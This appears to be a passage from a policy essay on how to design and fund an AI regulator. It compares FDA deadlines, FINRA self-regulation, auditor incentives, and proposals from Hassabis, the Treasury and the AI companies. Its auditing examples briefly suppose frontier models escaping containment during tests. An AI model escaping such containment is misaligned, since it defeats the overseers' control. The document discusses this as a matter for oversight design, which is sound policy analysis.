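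Clark Nardinelli and two FDA colleagues replied that the data contained errors and they found no statistically significant link after correcting them. Carpenter's team revised its data and maintained that the link held. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues reported a similar pattern with a wider set of safety problems. Difficult drugs might take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, but this probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which had taken even longer.

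The bunching of decisions is hard to dispute and would worry anyone designing an AI regulator, though I don't consider the safety finding settled.

The study tested the effects of deadlines, not fees, so a tax-funded agency could make the same mistakes if Congress gave it the same deadlines.

Faster decisions also have benefits. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs under the act saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper estimate of the years lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe was about 56,000. The balance could be worse for AI, because a company can withdraw a drug but not an open-weight model.

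*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes strict licensing but also recommends FDA-style fees to encourage prompt action. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would go further by giving the National Security Agency 30 days to evaluate a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. When the FDA misses a target date, by contrast, the drug stays off the market until the agency approves it. Under the Gottheimer-Lawler bill, a large enough cut to the reviewers' budget would in practice allow developers to release models without a completed evaluation.

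### How companies capture a regulator

An industry can capture its regulator without bribing anyone. Suppose a safety rule would cost five developers $1 billion each and spare 340 million Americans an expected loss of $30 each. The public would gain $10.2 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company would save $1 billion by blocking it, which is reason enough to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone will spend a day fighting over $30. The economist George Stigler made a similar argument in 1971 to explain why regulation so often serves the industry.

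AI companies and their investors have the money to lobby. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes what it considers excessive regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million, ten times CAISI's annual budget. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But the industry isn't united, and in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

Companies also lobby for better-funded testers. OpenAI has asked for more money for CAISI, and the British trade body techUK says in *Budget Bytes* (2026) that it had requested the funding increase for the AI Security Institute. They may sincerely want good tests. But a tester that cannot stop a release also gives companies useful advice and some credibility at little risk, so their support is weak evidence of how they would treat a regulator that could.

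A regulator's dependence on company information is harder to see than lobbying. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because the company had more of the relevant expertise. Boeing did not fully inform the agency's staff about a flight-control system that could push the plane's nose down. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would be in a similar position if developers chose which test results it saw.

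Free computing and model access create another kind of dependence. OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for their models, according to HM Treasury. The government is contributing £100 million. The lab isn't a regulator, but a regulator with the same arrangement might hesitate to act against either company. A regulator should pay for the computing and models it uses, or have a legal right to use them.

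Staff moving between a regulator and the firms it oversees causes the most suspicion, though the evidence is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of SEC lawyers by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that those who left for firms defending clients against the SEC had generally been tougher than colleagues who stayed. A lawyer can impress a future employer by winning difficult cases, but a patent examiner has less opportunity to show skill by being tough. An AI inspector who hopes to join a developer could be either more lenient or tougher as a result.

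A regulator that could not hire people with industry experience would lack much of the expertise it needs. According to the AI Security Institute, its chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University.

### The opposite mistake

A regulator can also be too strict, as critics say the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings about its approvals were too frequent to count.

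In the earlier invented example of a $5 trillion accident, a 0.1% risk amounts to $5 billion of expected harm. Subtracting that from $30 billion of benefits leaves society with an expected gain of $25 billion. An official who would lose her job after an accident, and would get no credit for a success, still has a reason to refuse.

Patients eventually made the harm of withholding drugs more visible. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency sped up its procedures for life-threatening diseases. AI developers could get attention without a protest, because they can tell Congress what a delay costs them and argue that China won't wait. The benefits most likely to go unnoticed are those to people who don't yet know what a model could do for them.

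Some bias towards caution is reasonable if an accident could be catastrophic, because a regulator can reverse a mistaken refusal a few months later but can't undo a mass-casualty attack. This argument is weaker for ordinary experiments. A regulator could often order a trial first, as Guerreiro and colleagues propose, and require the developer to run it on disconnected computers.

### Pay, cooling-off periods and secondments

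Congress can let an agency pay more than the general federal scale. It did this for the SEC in 2002, after the agency had lost about a third of its staff in three years. Turnover then fell, though the weak job market after the stock market crash probably helped. A special scale for AI inspectors would be worth its cost. It could never match the stock awards at a leading developer, but Britain's experience suggests that it might not have to. The AI Security Institute recruited many of its technical staff while advertising salaries of up to about £145,000, or roughly $195,000, which is close to the top of the general federal scale. London salaries are lower than those in San Francisco, so an American agency would probably need to offer somewhat more.

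Company shares can also make recruitment difficult. Federal ethics law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, so a recruit from Anthropic might have to sell shares. The recruit would also usually lose any shares that the company had promised but not yet delivered. The government can let officials postpone the capital gains tax on shares they have to sell, but this doesn't compensate them for the shares they lose.

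Under existing cooling-off rules, a former federal official may never represent a company before the government on a specific case he personally worked on, but in most jobs he can join the company immediately and advise it behind the scenes. A senior bank examiner assigned to one bank generally can't work for that bank for a year after leaving the regulator. This stricter rule would suit AI inspectors better. But a year is a long time in AI research, so the agency might have to pay former inspectors for part of it, or many good candidates would never apply.

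Secondments bring in expertise quickly. Federal law lets universities, non-profits and state governments lend employees to agencies, usually for up to two years at first, but companies can't lend staff under the same program. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also invites guest researchers. A Senate bill would add security rules for temporary fellows from outside government and extend NIST's special authority to hire technical experts to 2035, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Borrowed staff are well suited to building tests, but those whose employers receive money from a model's developer are a poor choice for deciding whether to suspend that model.

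### An advocate for the public

Most states pay a consumer advocate to oppose electricity companies when they ask regulators for higher prices. The advocate has its own lawyers and experts, so the regulator hears from someone other than the company. In 1992 Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a stronger version, in which a public interest group would see everything the regulator sees and could take the same legal action against a company as the regulator can.

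An AI advocate would need staff with security clearances, access to unpublished test results and the right to challenge an approval in court. The head of the agency it criticizes should not control its budget. The advocate would be most useful when the regulator had quietly decided to do nothing. But an advocate who spoke only about danger would make an overcautious agency even more cautious. Congress could also require the advocate's office to estimate the benefits lost through each long delay or refusal, and require the agency to answer both kinds of criticism in public.

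## Can an industry-funded body oversee its own members?

Several leading AI companies want a private body, funded by developers, to do much of a regulator's work. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

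### How FINRA works

FINRA is a non-profit corporation, and the federal government appoints none of its directors or staff, as FINRA (2023) told Congress. Its power comes from compulsory membership. Every brokerage firm must join before it can trade securities (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*), so a firm that dislikes the rules can't leave without giving up its business.

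FINRA's members pay fees based mainly on their trading and revenue. FINRA (2026) expects operating revenue of $1,623 million in 2026, including about $110 million from other regulators that hire it. The rest averages roughly $500,000 for each of its more than 3,000 members. The largest firms pay far more than that, but FINRA can usually displease any one of them without endangering its budget.

FINRA writes its own rules, subject to the SEC's approval. Minor changes take effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need public comment and SEC approval before they take effect, which often takes a few months.

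If FINRA's examiners find that a firm has charged customers hidden fees, FINRA can order repayment, fine the firm, suspend it or bar it from the business. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's budget assumes it will collect no fines, and staff pay does not depend on them, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. Staff therefore have little financial reason to punish firms unfairly. A body funded by its members' fees is more likely to punish them too little.

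FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), ran the Nasdaq stock market and also policed its dealers. Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, but in 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never quoted odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC concluded that the NASD had failed to enforce its rules, and made it give the public more say on its board. Today FINRA's public governors must outnumber those from the industry.

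Christie and Schultz found the pattern in published prices, but outsiders have no comparable data about what happens inside an AI laboratory.

FINRA's more recent record is mixed. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru reported in 2019 that about 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Of those who lost their jobs after misconduct, 44% found another in the industry within a year. But the researchers could calculate this only because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary histories. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) reports that FINRA's disciplinary actions fell by 22% in 2025, to 431, and links the fall to the Trump administration's lighter approach to regulation. Firms may also have behaved better. But if politics explains the fall, private status protects a regulator from the president less than its supporters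 might hope.

### Three versions for AI

Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body of this kind in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on July 14, 2026. AI companies would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would decide which models counted as frontier models by their scores on a set of tests, which it would update regularly. At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the review had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass it before going on sale in the United States.

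Like any review before release, this one would have missed most of what went wrong that July. Using test scores avoids a weakness of computing thresholds, which is that models trained more efficiently can stay below them. But a model cannot be tested before it exists, so the scores could not trigger an inspection before training starts. Hassabis suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. That would apply to research itself, but he does not explain how the body would enforce it.

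TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes the proposed board as majority-independent, but in his essay Hassabis promises only that independent experts would have seats. That difference is important given the NASD's experience. TechCentral also points out that Hassabis does not say how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a government agency that could, from its first day, block a release as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

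The Treasury's version became public three days after Hassabis's essay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg article in Claims Journal. The plan would have let AI companies set standards with Wall Street firms, which feared AI cyberattacks. It was meant to give developers more certainty after the government's abrupt action against Anthropic's models in June. The plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

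The companies then went ahead without the government. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies do not seem to have announced a launch by early December.

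| Part of FINRA | Hassabis's plan | Treasury proposal | Companies' own body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory membership | No, but developers would eventually need to pass its tests to sell in the US | Not public | No |
| Fees from the industry | Most of the budget | Not public | Probably |
| Power to write rules | Yes, mainly for tests | AI and financial firms would help set standards | Yes, for tests, incident reports and auditors |
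| Examinations | Tests before release | Some vetting of models | Possibly through auditors it certifies |
| Discipline | Could eventually keep a model off the US market | Not public | Not public |
| Government supervision | Yes, by an agency he does not name | The SEC | None |

The companies' version lacks the compulsory membership and government supervision that let FINRA enforce its rules on unwilling firms. It could still be useful, for example by setting common rules for reporting accidents, which would help developers learn from one another.

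The voluntary accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September is even looser. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves important questions open. At a White House meeting on December 3, the companies committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company will also form its own monitoring team.

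### A market in auditors

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets." The government would set the required results and license private regulators to achieve them, and every developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. For example, the government might limit how often models may escape during tests. One regulator might then require its clients to keep test machines offline, while another might monitor every action and cut the connection as soon as it detected a problem. The regulators would compete to find effective methods at the lowest cost.

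Thomas, a Harvard law student who favors an SRO, objects that the government would need its own tests to know whether the private regulators' results were valid. This is harder when accidents are rare. If the limit were one escape in 100,000 runs, an inspector would need to see about 300,000 independent runs without an escape to be 95% confident that a developer meets it. So the government would probably have to check the methods as well as the results, which leaves less room for competition.

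The FRONTIER Act would apply a similar idea by licensing auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). To get a license, an auditor would have to explain how it will assess developers. The act would require the largest developers to hire an IVO, whereas California's SB 813 made this voluntary.

In the version of SB 813 that Thomas described in April 2026, a state commission would license the auditors, and developers that passed an audit would get some protection from lawsuits. That protection is an odd reward for safety, because it weakens the threat of lawsuits over smaller accidents, where the threat works best. The governor reportedly signed the bill in September, so the final terms may differ.

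*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* would give members of a private oversight body similar protection, but all of them could lose it if one member's failure led the government to decertify the body. That would give careful developers a reason to watch careless ones. Thomas notes that this incentive is weak if a body has only a few members.

### What happens when firms choose their own auditors

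An auditor that depends on its clients for work has a reason to hide their faults. Suppose an auditor discovers a serious fault in a developer's containment system. If it reports the fault, the developer will take its business elsewhere and the auditor will lose $20 million in future profits. If it hides the fault and the government finds out, the auditor will lose a license worth $200 million. On these invented numbers, hiding the fault is more profitable if the chance of discovery is below 10%. If the government assigned auditors instead, the auditor would lose no business by reporting the fault, so even a small chance of discovery would deter it from hiding one.

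The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares AI developers paying for their own evaluations to sellers of mortgage securities paying the agencies that rated those securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The housing crash surprised many other people too, so the payments were probably not the only reason the ratings were wrong.

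Better evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the state's environmental regulator for two years. They randomly selected 233 of 473 factories for the new system and left the rest under the old rules. The researchers assigned auditors to the selected factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from technical colleges repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

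Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if the auditors had made them up. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Firms that worked under both systems were more accurate at factories in the new one than at those that paid them directly.

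The factories responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest ones. That is modest but impressive, given that the pollution limits stayed the same.

The Gujarat experiment is unusually strong evidence that an auditor's honesty depends on who chooses and pays it. It can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because random assignment, central payment and rechecks all began together. The result is also harder to apply to AI, because a model's tendency to escape is harder to remeasure than smoke, and only a few organizations can test a frontier model properly, whereas Gujarat had plenty of auditors.

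Preventing developers from choosing their auditors conflicts with the idea of a market in auditors, because developers then can't reward better ones. A regulator could restore some competition by assigning more work to auditors whose findings held up when rechecked. Auditors would then compete on accuracy instead of trying to please developers.

### Boeing's employees

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a company's own staff do the regulator's work. The Boeing employees who did much of the FAA's certification work depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that a House committee later published, 39% of the employees in these roles who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% said they feared consequences if they reported it.

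Boeing failed to fully explain the 737 MAX's flight-control system to the FAA, and the system had become much more powerful during development. After two of the planes crashed, a 2020 law gave the FAA a say in which company employees could act on the agency's behalf and restricted delegation for critical new systems.

Delegation alone can't explain the accidents, because the FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer. But aircraft engineers had long experience and detailed technical standards, which AI testers lack. The teams that developers are forming under the White House accord will therefore have to make more judgments that their employers could influence.

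### Is it a cartel?

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs rules, according to CNA, but objects to a few dominant companies writing them. Cohere competes with these companies, so it has an interest in the outcome.

Antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Agreeing on a shared method for testing models carries a fairly low legal risk, but agreeing to delay new models is much riskier because it limits what rivals offer customers. Safety might not be a good enough defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering was dangerous, but the court would not accept a defense that competition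 itself was harmful. Developers that defended a joint slowdown by saying competition made them move too fast would be making much the same argument.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust cases may also deter cooperation that plainly benefits the public. Lawfare reports that Anthropic has asked for clearer rules on the subject. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, but a favorable answer doesn't stop competitors or customers from suing. Le360 (2026) reports that even a body created by the industry would need a law, partly to avoid accusations of collusion. A law seems necessary for a body that could order a slowdown, but not for one that only published test methods.

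The White House adviser David Sacks has also warned of an AI cartel. He told companies worried about the pace of AI to slow down individually, which avoids the antitrust problem but brings back the collective action problem.

Thomas thinks the big laboratories would gain little by writing expensive rules, since anyone who can afford a frontier model can afford the paperwork. Hassabis would also exempt models below the frontier. These points answer only part of Gomez's complaint. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their best models, so a rule against open weights would hurt some of their competitors far more than it would hurt them. Such a rule might be justified for a dangerous model, but these three companies should not decide whether it is.

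### How much power can a private body hold?

Congress can let a private body help enforce federal law only if a government agency supervises it. *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* tested what that supervision requires. FINRA tried to expel Alpine, a Utah brokerage, in a fast-track proceeding for allegedly disobeying an earlier order. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the firm would be out of business by then. In 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal. The ruling covers only expulsion and leaves FINRA's other powers in place for now.

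An AI body with compulsory membership would face the same limit, because expulsion would close a developer's frontier business. Suspending one dangerous model for a few days might be easier to defend. A safer design would have the private body recommend a suspension and a government official approve it the same day.

The supervising agency must also have real control over the rules. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write safety rules for horse racing under FTC supervision. An appeals court struck down the arrangement in 2022 because the FTC could reject the authority's rules only on narrow grounds. Congress quickly changed the law to let the FTC rewrite the rules, but lawsuits over the authority's enforcement powers continued.

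The Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees an SRO for futures traders, and the FTC supervises the racing authority, although Fortune (2026) describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit power to delegate to SROs and oversee them. Congress could therefore choose an agency that knows more about AI than the SEC does.

These rules limit how far an SRO can escape presidential control. The president can't dismiss FINRA's examiners, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* he can probably dismiss the SEC commissioners who can overrule them. If Congress let Gadinis's independent board punish developers, the president could probably also dismiss the leaders of any agency supervising the board.

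### When self-regulation works

The best argument for an SRO is that it can change its rules quickly. FINRA can make a minor rule change immediately, while the FTC can take years to make an uncontroversial one. AI tests go out of date quickly, so this is a large advantage. A private body could also pay market salaries and borrow researchers from its members to write technical rules. Thomas adds that AI companies already influence policy by lobbying in private, and that an SRO would move some of that influence into a public process.

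ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that developers' knowledge should inform the rules but argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them". The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes a sensible compromise in which AI companies could fund shared testing tools but not the work of deciding what counts as safe.

Two older experiments in self-regulation had different results. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's reactors. The institute shares its ratings with the companies' chief executives, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premium. Emergency shutdowns fell sharply over the next decade, though stricter government rules also contributed. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program began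 in the United States in 1988 without outside audits or real penalties. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its members were reducing toxic emissions more slowly than comparable firms outside the program.

Like the nuclear companies, AI developers are few, and one company's accident could bring strict rules for all of them. But most of the nuclear companies had local monopolies on electricity, so helping another company fix its reactors rarely meant helping a direct competitor, as it would for AI developers. The nuclear companies also knew that a government regulator could close their plants if self-regulation failed.

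An industry-funded AI body would have the best chance of overseeing its members if every frontier developer had to join and a government agency could rewrite the body's rules or stop a model when the body would not. The body, rather than the developer, should choose and pay the auditors, and a separate team should recheck some of their work. Inspectors would need access during training and internal tests, not just before release. The agency would need enough engineers of its own to recognize a bad audit, so the body would reduce the cost of oversight to taxpayers but not eliminate it.

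Hassabis's plan could become something like this if Congress made it compulsory and extended it to research. As reported so far, the companies' own body cannot stop members from leaving if they find the rules too expensive.
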